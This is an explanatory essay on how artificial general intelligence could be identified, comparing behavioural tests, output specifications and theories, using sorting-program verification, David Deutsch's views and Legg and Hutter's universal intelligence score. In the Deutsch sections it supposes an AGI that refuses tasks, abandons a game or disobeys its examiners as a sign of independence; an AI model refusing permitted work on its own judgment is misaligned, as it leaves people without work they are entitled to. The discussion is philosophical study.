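# Identifying artificial general intelligence: theoretical specification and behavioural testing

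## What it means to identify a general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a program that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people can do. The term became popular around 2000 among computer scientists who felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Telling whether a given program is an AGI is a separate problem from building one, and people approach it in roughly three ways. Some want a theory of how general intelligence works before they judge any machine. Others draw up a list of abilities and check a system against it. A third group holds that a system's behaviour is sufficient evidence. A sorting program, though far simpler than any candidate for AGI, shows what each approach can achieve.

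### Three ways to establish that a program sorts

A program is a finite set of instructions that turns inputs into outputs. A sorting program takes a list such as 3, 1, 2 and returns 1, 2, 3. Suppose someone hands over a program and claims that it sorts lists.

The quickest check is to run the program on some lists. This is a behavioural test, which judges a system only by its outputs on chosen inputs. The tester doesn't need access to the code, and one wrong output refutes the claim. Right outputs establish much less, because there are so many possible lists. For n whole numbers of 32 bits each, there are 2³²ⁿ. For lists of only two numbers, that is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, and a computer testing a billion lists per second would need about 585 years to try them all.

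Testing can miss faults that occur only on inputs nobody tries. Tim Peters designed the sorting method TimSort for Python in 2002. Other programmers ported it to Java and Android, and by 2015 it was running on billions of devices (de Gouw and de Boer, 2015, *Fixing the Sorting Algorithm for Android, Java and Python*). TimSort divides a list into stretches that are already in order, called runs, and records their lengths while it merges them. Each run in the record should be longer than the next two combined. This rule keeps the record short, so the programmers reserved little memory for it.

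But the code checked the rule only at the end of the record. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, give the example of runs with lengths 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30. TimSort merges the 25 with the 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. The last three now obey the rule, so the merging stops, although 120 is less than 80 plus 45. The researchers constructed lists that trigger this fault repeatedly. One of them, with 67,108,864 items, needs 41 places in a record for which Java had reserved 40, so the program crashes. They found the fault because they tried to prove TimSort correct and could not.

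A proof from the code covers every input at once. The documentation of djbsort (2026), a library of sorting programs, explains that if a program only takes the smaller or larger of two numbers at each step, it is enough to check it on lists of zeros and ones. Suppose such a program fails on some list and puts 27 before 18. If we replace every number that is 27 or more with a 1, and every smaller number with a 0, the replacement never reverses the order of two numbers. The program therefore moves the ones and zeros along the same paths as the original numbers, and a 1 comes out ahead of a 0. So a program that fails on any list of n numbers also fails on a list of n zeros and ones, and there are only 2ⁿ of those.

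The saving is greater still when the program consists of merging steps. Four test inputs can prove that a step correctly merges any sorted list of three numbers with any sorted list of five. The tests amount to a proof only because the tester already knows how the program works, since four right answers from an unknown program would not guarantee a right answer on a fifth input. The djbsort tools supply this knowledge by analysing the compiled machine code, one list length at a time.

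A proof also establishes only the stated property. De Gouw and colleagues proved that a repaired TimSort always finishes without crashing, but not that its output is in order or contains the right items. Java's maintainers chose a different repair, reserving more memory without a machine-checked proof. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018), in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, later found a bug in the Java version that can make it fail partway through execution.

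The remaining approach is to write down the conditions a sorted result must satisfy and check each output against them. Two conditions seem to be enough: the output is in order, and it contains the same items as the input. Both are easy to check without knowing the right answer beforehand. But the test now depends on having the right conditions. Without the second one, a program that answers 1, 2, 3 to every input passes. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) describes a student project in which nine groups tried to verify sorting programs. Three of the groups wrote conditions that contradicted one another. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so their proofs succeeded but showed nothing about the programs. The other groups could all prove that the output was sorted, and struggled mainly to prove that it contained the same items as the input.

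Both conditions may still leave out something a user wants. A manager who sorts an alphabetical staff list by department will probably expect the names within each department to stay alphabetical. Computer scientists call this property stability. Cohen and Sakaguchi (2024) observe in *A bargain for mergesorts* that most exercises in proving sorting programs correct do not cover it.

### What "specification" can mean

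In the sorting example, we can at least write an output specification, which states which outputs are correct for which inputs. "Specification" can also mean a description of how a program works, such as cutting the list into runs and merging them in pairs. To tell from that description whether the program sorts, we also need a theory that identifies which ways of working amount to sorting.

Cohen and Sakaguchi supply such a theory for programs that sort by merging. Roughly, such a program sorts correctly and is stable if it handles its sorted pieces only through a few basic operations, such as merging, and if replacing every merge with plain joining, one piece after the other, would make it return every list unchanged. They proved this once, and the result applies to many programs that differ considerably in their details.

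A theoretical specification of AGI would describe how a program works and include a theory of which ways of working amount to general intelligence. Today's leading candidates are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. The engineers who build one can list every number and every step of arithmetic, so in one sense they have a complete description. But they have no accepted theory of which networks are generally intelligent. Someone who demands a specification of AGI may want the correct outputs, the description or the theory, and these demands are not equally reasonable. A person can judge some outputs without a description or a theory, for example by seeing that a sorting program has put a list in the wrong order.

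### Why general intelligence is harder

Users who disagree about stability can add or omit a line in the specification. General intelligence has no comparable specification. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) sets out what is missing from the obvious first attempt, "performs at the level of a human". Humans differ widely in ability, education and access to tools. Nobody has settled which tasks count, how to combine the results into one verdict, or how much time and computing power the system may use.

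Whether a system is judged competent can depend on the task distribution, which is the set of tasks that a claim of competence covers, together with the probability of meeting each. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of short writing tasks and 20% of projects that last for weeks. If 90% of the tasks are short, its overall success rate is 87.5%. If half are short, the rate is 57.5%. An examiner who requires 80% overall will accept the system in the first case and reject it in the second. An examiner who requires 80% on each kind of task will reject it in both.

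Earlier attempts to name a single task that would demonstrate general intelligence have not held up. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Machines later beat the best players but could do little else. Adding more tasks does not obviously help. The essay imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines the best specialised programs available. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most others, and it might not be able to apply what it learned in one field to another, which many people regard as the point of being general.

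It is also unclear whether outputs are the right thing to test. A behavioural property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not on how its code is written. Sorting correctly is a behavioural property, but sorting by merging is not, because a program that uses another method can give the same outputs. Meredith Ringel Morris told Scientific American that she and her colleagues at Google DeepMind chose to grade systems by what they can do rather than how they do it. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, objects in an interview reported in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer the simplest query. Because his objection concerns the resources a system needs, giving more correct answers would not meet it.

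### Rival definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues draw on psychology and require the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, which they measure across ten areas such as reasoning and memory. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it. By his measure, a program that could do most office work after enormous training could still do poorly, while a quick learner that had not yet studied any profession would do well despite being unable to do that work.

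In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used six kinds of definition to assess the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition looks at | Is the claim established? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence of actual replacement |
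| Place in a classification of capabilities | No |
| Profile of human-like mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
| Nothing: the term suits no yes-or-no verdict | No answer |

These verdicts are one researcher's own scoring, based on evidence from 2024 and 2025. Newer systems may well have changed some of the answers. The rows disagree because the definitions differ, since the researcher applied all six kinds to the same claim and evidence.

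Many definitions of AGI come from the firms that sell the systems, and these firms have an interest in which definition is used. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that a firm's definition tends to become tied to whatever its best model does well. Differences in definition also account for much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

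Some critics doubt that there is anything to identify. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, artificial or natural, because different problems call for different abilities, some of which trade off against each other. Young children, for instance, learn fast but plan badly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that intelligence defined by human abilities should not be called "general", since human competence is itself narrow. This is a serious objection to the term AGI, but it matters less for the practical question, because a person who drops the term may still want to know whether a system can be trusted with most of the work that people do.

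### The dispute in 2026

In March 2026, *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) still reported a consensus that nobody had achieved AGI, though the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and co-authors reject that view. In September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI had come years earlier, with the first large language models. Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularise the term, had used Astra and found it fast but without a creative spark. The disagreement continued in November. The management scholar Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, took AGI to mean matching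 most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, which implies that he did not think it had arrived. When an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had used Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, Elon Musk declared that even superintelligence was here. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that machines still could not fully master driving, which most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

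## The view that a theory of explanation must come first

Most people who argued in 2026 about whether AGI had arrived pointed to what machines could or could not yet do. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks that no amount of improvement at existing tasks will produce an AGI. In "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay in Aeon magazine, he argues that one ability, creating new explanations, distinguishes people from every other known system. In his view, programmers must understand how that ability works before they can build an AGI. The theory they need would also let them identify AGIs, because they could determine which algorithms have the ability "without ever running them as programs".

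### Why such a program must exist

Deutsch starts from the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer can do the work of any other computer, given the right program and enough time and memory. He extends this to physics in an abridgement of the essay (Oxford Martin School, 2012), where he argues that a program can imitate, in as much detail as we like, anything that the laws of physics make an object do. He says he proved this in the 1980s, using quantum theory. Since a brain is a physical object, some program can do whatever a brain does.

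In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one participant asked whether the proof was widely accepted and said they had found little discussion of it, most of it critical. The conclusion may not depend on the proof. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) argues more briefly that if a brain can think, it seems natural that a machine could too.

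We cannot learn from either argument which program to write. Both are also compatible with building an AGI without a theory of explanation. If engineers copied a whole human brain into a computer accurately enough, then by Deutsch's own reasoning the copy would think, and the engineers would have good grounds for saying so because they knew what they had copied. Nobody can do this today, but it would be an exception to the claim that the theory has to come first.

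### What it means to create an explanation

An explanation accounts for why something happens, so it can cover cases unlike any seen before. Deutsch recalls thousands of days on which the year on the calendar began with 19. Someone who only extended the pattern would have expected 19 on 1 January 2000 too. The change to 20 did not surprise Deutsch, who knew how people number years.

Deutsch gives an older example in his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. A person watches someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and put dry kindling in it. To learn to make fire this way, the watcher has to guess what each action is for. Most first guesses are wrong, so the watcher also needs a way to find and correct the errors. Deutsch takes this account from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that all new knowledge comes from guessing ("conjecture") and criticism. By contrast, Deutsch reads Richard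 Byrne's research on gorillas as showing that apes can pick up useful behaviour from one another without understanding its purpose.

This is a problem for behavioural tests, because an ape and a person may perform the same action for different reasons. Deutsch makes a similar point about the mirror test, which an animal passes by using a mirror to find out something about itself. He thinks programmers could easily write a program that passes the test but can do nothing else, whereas an AGI would be capable of self-awareness because it could become aware of anything.

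Deutsch's account of prehistory separates ability from behaviour even further. He argues that early humans must have been able to think creatively, or their children could not have learned language, yet they made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. He concludes that their cultures trained children so harshly to conform that the adults could no longer deviate. If he is right, an observer who spent a lifetime with such a group would probably have seen no inventions, although everyone in it had been born with general intelligence. But Deutsch infers the harsh training from the lack of progress. He grants Matt Ridley's point that larger populations progress faster, and simply denies that population was ever the biggest factor.

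An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast challenged Deutsch with a survey of American adults. Between 21% and 24% of them scored at the lowest level of literacy, meaning they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. The interviewer asked whether these people could really come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch's 2019 essay implies that only speed and memory make thinkers differ in what they can understand. The survey does not refute this, since people can fail a task through lack of schooling or interest. But if no failure counts against a person's ability, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

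### Temperature conversion and dark matter

"Creative Blocks" uses a thought experiment to explain why ordinary specification fails for AGI. A customer who wants a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit can give the programmers a list of every input with its correct output. For temperatures from −50.0 to 50.0 in steps of 0.1 degrees, the list has 1,001 rows, and any program that reproduces them all does what she asked.

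Now suppose she wants a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity would account for how galaxies move. This time she can't list the acceptable outputs, because she would have to think of the explanations herself, and then none of them would be new when the program produced one. Deutsch concludes that only an algorithm with the right ability will do, and that writing this algorithm is the job she wanted to give the programmers.

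The argument works against lists, but a specification can also state conditions, as it did for sorting. One LessWrong reader suggested that an explanation of dark matter only has to be consistent with the existing data, and that a computer can check this by itself. This condition is too weak, because a table of every measurement ever made would agree with all the data and explain nothing. Deutsch, again following Popper, denies that there is any fixed criterion for true explanations, or even for probably true ones, because thinkers revise their standards. This philosophical position is harder to establish than the point about lists.

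Even if he is right about it, people can judge an explanation after they have seen it. Physicists regularly judge the ideas in papers whose contents they could not have listed in advance. The thought experiment shows why the customer cannot write her order in the usual form, but not that she would be unable to recognise a good explanation when she received one.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a test in which examiners give a program only the science known before 1901. As the Chinese technology writer 程 (2026) describes it in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, they then see whether the program can work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and E = mc². This avoids the problem of the list, because the examiners have the acceptable answers but the program would not have seen them.

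However, the people who build the program know relativity too, and some of that knowledge could reach the program through a stray later textbook or a hint in the design. Deutsch anticipated this kind of cheating when he ruled out programmers who make the discovery themselves and hide it in the program. A program that stored Einstein's papers might give the same outputs as one that derived them. So whether a program created an explanation depends on what went into it beforehand, not just on its behaviour, and the examiners in Hassabis's test would have to check that separately.

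### Refusal and the disobedience test

In his 2019 essay, Deutsch adds a second reason why an AGI cannot have an output specification: it has "no fixed, testable criterion for what shall be a successful output". He contrasts an AGI with a chess engine. Since Alan Turing's first design in 1948, programmers have improved chess engines by confining their search ever more tightly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide in the middle of a game to play the most interesting move or invent a different game, or it could refuse to play at all.

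A low score is therefore ambiguous, because an AGI that does not care to take part gets the same zero as a program that cannot do the task. A high score does not have this problem, though it may have others. Refusal is also weak evidence that a program is an AGI, since a broken program fails to do what it is told too. Lacking a fixed criterion of success cannot be what makes a program an AGI, because a program that prints random letters also lacks one.

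An examiner cannot test for independence directly, because any mark scheme turns the behaviour it rewards into a form of compliance. Deutsch imagines disobedience as a compulsory school subject, with daily lessons and an exam at the end of term. Pupils who disobeyed in order to pass would be obeying the school, while pupils who really defied it might sit quietly, follow every other rule, and fail.

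The paradox depends on the pupils knowing, or having learned through training, what earns marks. It is therefore a strong objection to training a program to disobey and then treating its disobedience as a sign of independence. It has less force against someone who observes without setting an exam. A teacher can notice over several years that a pupil drops assignments for projects of her own and, unlike a pupil who is merely absent, can give sensible reasons for it.

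### Recognition without a theory

Near the end of the same essay, Deutsch says he shares Turing's supposition that we will know an AGI when we see one. At first sight this undermines his argument that we need a theory that classifies programs without running them, because we would not need one if we could recognise an AGI by looking.

Deutsch answers that being able to recognize an AGI does not help anyone to build one. He calls this a "partial ability to recognize success", and the difficulty is clearest with evolutionary algorithms, which start with many random variants of a program, keep the ones that score best, vary those, and repeat. The method needs an automatic way to score which of two poor programs is closer to the goal. Turing's test, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person, does not provide one. The judge must be able to think,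 so automating the judging would require already having an AGI. There is also no reason to expect that a program that fools the judge for longer is closer to being a person.

Two replies on LessWrong weaken this argument. The first is that human intelligence came from evolution, which had no such test as its goal. The second is that an uncertain score can still be useful, since a scorer that catches only some failures gives the process something to select on. Deutsch's essay answers the first reply only in part. He accepts that evolution produced thinkers, but objects that repeating the experiment in a simulation would cause vast suffering and might end in another static culture. These are reasons not to try it, but they do not show that it would fail.

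Deutsch's main thesis is that a theory must come before anyone can build an AGI, and it is open to the objections just given. He does not consistently hold that a theory must also come before anyone can identify one. With a theory, people could still do what recognition does not allow, which is to identify an AGI that refused to cooperate or had never run, and to rule out a program that merely looked like one.

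### Classifying a program without predicting it

Deutsch's writings contain a second apparent conflict. He wants a theory that would let people determine, by examining an algorithm, whether it can create explanations. But he also says that nobody can prove from an AGI's initial state what it will never think, except by running it. This raises the question of whether a theory can classify a program whose outputs it does not predict.

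In simple cases, we can prove that a program will keep producing new results without knowing what they all are. Take a program that goes through the whole numbers in order and prints the primes, which are the numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime, so with unlimited memory the program will keep printing new numbers forever, even though nobody knows most of them. A theory of explanation might likewise show that a program can keep producing new ideas without saying what they will be.

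We can also prove that the prime-printer will never print 9, because 9 is divisible by 3. But according to Deutsch, there is no proof that an AGI will never reach a given idea. The theory would have to show that the way the program works leaves every idea within its reach, which it could do without predicting which ideas the program will have. General limits on what can be proved about programs do not rule out such a proof for a particular program.

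Taken literally, Deutsch's statement is too strong. A computer with a fixed amount of memory cannot store an idea that needs more memory than it has, and an engineer can establish this from its hardware specifications. Deutsch allows for limits of speed and memory when he compares humans with AGIs, so he presumably means that no other limit puts an idea out of reach.

A theory of explanation would itself need to be tested. Popper held that we use evidence to test theories, not to generate them, and Deutsch agrees. Suppose that, according to the theory, program A can create explanations and program B cannot. The obvious way to test this is to run both programs, but someone must then recognise new explanations in the outputs, and A may refuse to produce any. Researchers could also check the theory against people, but their only evidence that people create explanations is what people have said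 and done. A well-tested theory might let us classify a new program before running it, but we could not get such a theory without relying on behaviour somewhere.

### The quantum gravity exchange

On 24 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer. According to Telecom Live's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, Mathias Döpfner asked Altman on stage about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford.

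In a hypothetical case quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that in a few years a model called GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. The model could also tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had chosen to work on them, but "it still just looked like a language model output". Altman asked whether that would convince him, and Deutsch answered "I think it would, yes", according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

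Deutsch's answer concedes one point, since everything in Altman's example reaches the judge as text and Deutsch did not ask for a theory of how GPT-8 works before he would accept it. This rules out reading "Creative Blocks" as saying that only a theory can identify an AGI. The answer does fit his 2019 remark that we will know an AGI when we see one.

Altman's test has little in common with the tests engineers use. Nobody has an answer key for quantum gravity, and nobody can reuse the problem once a solution is public. Failure would not show that a system lacks general intelligence, since no human has solved the problem either. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts* reports Deutsch's response to the test in more detail. He says that AGI cannot be tested like a piece of software. "How do we know that people are general intelligences? By telling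 their story." He argues that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, and that a system that turns prompts into outputs is only carrying out someone else's motivations.

A correct theory of quantum gravity might have come from a physicist's unpublished notes in the training data, or from a researcher who steered the model at every step. The story of where the problem came from and which ideas failed along the way helps to rule this out, as the sealed library does in Hassabis's test. But a language model trained on many scientists' memoirs could also write a plausible story afterwards. Deutsch's judge would want to compare the story with records of what the program did, which are evidence beyond its outputs on chosen inputs.

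Windows Central raises a different doubt, that a model which solved quantum gravity might still not have mastered a wide range of topics. Hassabis's own standard is wider. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as requiring all the cognitive abilities that humans have, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics and a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about AI, shares this definition. For Deutsch a single discovery can be enough, because he thinks creating explanations is one ability that extends to every subject. His verdict on GPT-8 would therefore rest on a theory after all, though a much less detailed one than he asks for in "Creative Blocks". Someone who thinks intelligence consists of many separate abilities could decline to call the model an AGI on the basis of the same discovery.

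### Whether the theory already exists

Several LessWrong readers thought Deutsch was asking for something computer scientists already had. One argued that creativity is just search, in which a program generates hypotheses at random, works out their consequences and discards those that conflict with the data. On this view, the remaining problem is engineering, and philosophy has little to add. The search would be slow, and would have to be made efficient by learning from similar problems, as chess grandmasters do when they rely more on memory than on trying out moves.

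Vaniver, another participant in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, replied that "just search" is correct but unhelpful, like saying that dark matter is just physics. Someone else compared it to defining sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms. These replies seem right for the purpose of identifying an AGI, because chess engines and programs that try every combination of a lock also search. Deutsch wrote in 2019 that the quest for understanding is "in the broadest sense" a search problem. He objects that the searches programmers know how to write have a goal fixed in advance, while a thinker's goals change during the search.

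A more technical objection was that Ray Solomonoff had already formalised the process. Solomonoff induction considers every hypothesis that a program can express and gives more weight to the simple ones that fit the data. One reader applied this to the calendar. Nobody could guess from the years 1990 to 1999 alone that 2000 comes next. A learner given the years 1900 to 1999 could discover that each digit goes up by one, that 0 follows 9, and that the digit to its left then goes up, which makes 2000 a reasonable guess. The learner would also have to consider that the count might return to 1900. Another reader added that people learn from language, images and sound as well as from dates, and that Deutsch had attacked only a naive kind of induction.

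Critics of this objection replied that statistical methods fail when their assumptions are false. Recording the date every second instead of every day gives far more data but doesn't help with the year 2000. A program that tested every possible explanation of dark matter would also be too slow, like a Go player that examined every possible sequence of moves. The reader who had raised Solomonoff accepted that faster methods were needed, but said that people had built time-limited versions that worked as expected.

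One participant thought the two sides were closer than they sounded, since both wanted a system that could find explanatory models among infinitely many possibilities. But they differ on whether a system that predicts well must also have an explanation. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow may be right for a poor reason, such as that it always has. Knowing that the Earth rotates and that the sun has fuel left also tells you what would make the forecast fail. Deutsch says only a tiny part of thinking is about prediction, while a LessWrong reader put the share at 80%, but neither gave a measurement.

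Deutsch also expects the missing theory to be short, because humans have the ability and apes do not. He argues that the information for it must therefore lie in the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees, and that perhaps only a single idea is missing. A reader replied that intelligence might need four components, A, B, C and D, of which chimpanzees have the first three. The genetic difference would then contain only D, and a programmer starting from nothing would still need the other three. The reply is sound, and it applies to identification too, since we could not use a theory of D alone to determine whether a program had the other components.

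Nobody has yet written a theory of explanation as an algorithm, and Deutsch does not claim to have one. In 2012 he wrote that no one was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the summary of a talk by Deutsch and Siskin includes the points that AGI is inevitable but very hard and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. Popper's account of conjecture and criticism describes what thinkers do, but it does not specify which operations in a program would count as a conjecture, so nobody can yet apply Deutsch's standard to a program's code.

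## Defining general intelligence mathematically

Unlike Deutsch, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter started from an agent's ability to obtain rewards in unfamiliar environments. In 2000 he gave a complete mathematical definition of an ideal agent of this kind, which he called AIXI. He and Shane Legg later used the same mathematics to define a score for any agent. If this score measures what people mean by intelligence, a program's intelligence can be expressed as a number. However, nobody can compute the score exactly, and it depends on a choice of programming language that the theory does not specify.

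### From prediction to action

Hutter built on Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction that LessWrong readers cited against Deutsch. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, it uses every program whose output begins that way. One program doubles each number's position and continues with 10. Another computes 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 for each position k and continues with 58. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and so reward people for preferring the simpler rule.

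Solomonoff quantified this preference by weighting programs according to their length. A program is a string of bits, and each extra bit halves its weight, so a program of n bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose only two programs fit the data, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which gives the shorter program 80% of the total and the longer one 20%. If the next number contradicts one of the programs, the method discards that program. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any finite data, and the method combines all their predictions.

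If some program generates a sequence of zeros and ones, the method is guaranteed to make no more wrong predictions than a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Leike and Hutter (2015) restate this result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

AIXI also chooses actions, and after each one it receives an observation and a reward. The candidate programs now describe environments, taking the agent's actions as input and producing observations and rewards. AIXI discards the programs that conflict with its history and gives more weight to the shorter ones among the rest. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, allowing for what it would learn and do at every later step.

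Suppose the two programs again have weights of 80% and 20%, and the agent can go left or right once. The shorter program predicts a reward of 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right. The longer one predicts 0 for left and 1 for right. The expected reward is 0.40 for left and 0.52 for right, so AIXI goes right even though the more probable program predicts a higher reward for left.

### The universal intelligence score

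Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Almost any task can serve as an environment. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, but a good agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. The score adds up an agent's results over all such environments:

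Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine. This machine is a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.
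- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, while a random string of the same length almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment and does not have an especially short description. A simple agent that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher because it can exploit easy patterns in many environments.

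Since π is only a rule from histories to actions, two programs that behave identically get the same score. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. Their formula therefore specifies intelligence the way the conditions on a sorted list specify sorting, except that it gives a degree of success instead of a pass or fail. AIXI describes one way to reach the highest score.

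The proof that AIXI has the highest score is short, because AIXI by definition maximises the weighted sum used to calculate the score. Legg and Hutter derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI. So the proof is not evidence that the score measures intelligence. To argue that it does, we have to rely on the informal definition and on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data.

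Legg and Hutter defend Occam's razor with a story. A stranger offers someone twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and hands each over if the person says yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible person will say yes, but this time the stranger shoots anyone who does. A dim person who missed the pattern might say no and survive. They argue that the intelligent choice is the one we should expect to succeed given good prior assumptions, and the weights in the formula reward such choices on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to the razor.

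### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A is a specialist that earns 0.9 in the first and 0 in the other two, and agent B earns 0.5 in all three.

| Environment | Complexity on machine 1 | Complexity on machine 2 | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

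On machine 1 the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A scores 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45, and B scores 0.5 × 7/8 = 0.4375, so A is more intelligent. On machine 2 the first environment has weight 1/8. A's score falls to 0.1125 while B's stays at 0.4375, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed its behaviour.

The machines differ as programming languages do, in that a task that takes one command in one may take a page in another. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to any complexity. This addition hardly matters when we measure a file of a million bits, but it can matter a great deal in the score, where complexity is an exponent. The two extra bits in the example cut A's score to a quarter, and a translator of 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

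Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. They also listed objectivity among the merits of their definition, which is hard to reconcile with this dependence on the reference machine.

Leike and Hutter later showed how large the effect can be. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, they construct a reference machine that gives a large weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent disobeys. Suppose an AIXI built on this machine gives 99% probability to the punishing environment and slightly under 1% to the normal one. Disobedience then has an expected value below 0.01, since its value is 0 in the first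 environment and at most 1 in the second. If obedience has an expected value above 0.01, AIXI obeys. Even if it is in the normal environment, it never finds out, because both hypotheses predict the same observations for as long as it obeys.

Such an agent can fail at very easy tasks. If AIXI is rewarded for predicting every third bit of a sequence correctly and the others incorrectly, it can keep earning a third of the available reward, while random guessing would earn half. Pure prediction does not have this problem because a predictor sees the right answer after every guess and can correct a bad starting assumption, whereas an agent never sees what the actions it avoided would have earned.

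An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score almost as badly as possible on another. Any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

Leike and Hutter agree that such contrived machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would exclude them. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but his procedure has no stable solution. Requiring short translators between machines is not enough either. If the threshold is 1/1024 instead of 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with about 10 extra bits. For the ordinary machine to run the dogmatic machine's programs, the translator has to include the arbitrary rule, but that rule may be short. We also have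 to choose a machine before we can measure a translator's length.

Peter Sunehag and Hutter studied how to construct better machines, on which useful programs are short, but *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that they too began from an initial reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes from the negative results that if some class of machines is good for induction, it cannot allow arbitrary weights.

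### Proofs about AIXI

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| AIXI has the highest score on the machine used to define it | True by construction |
| No agent does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | True, but equally true of every other agent |
| AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own course of action | Proved |
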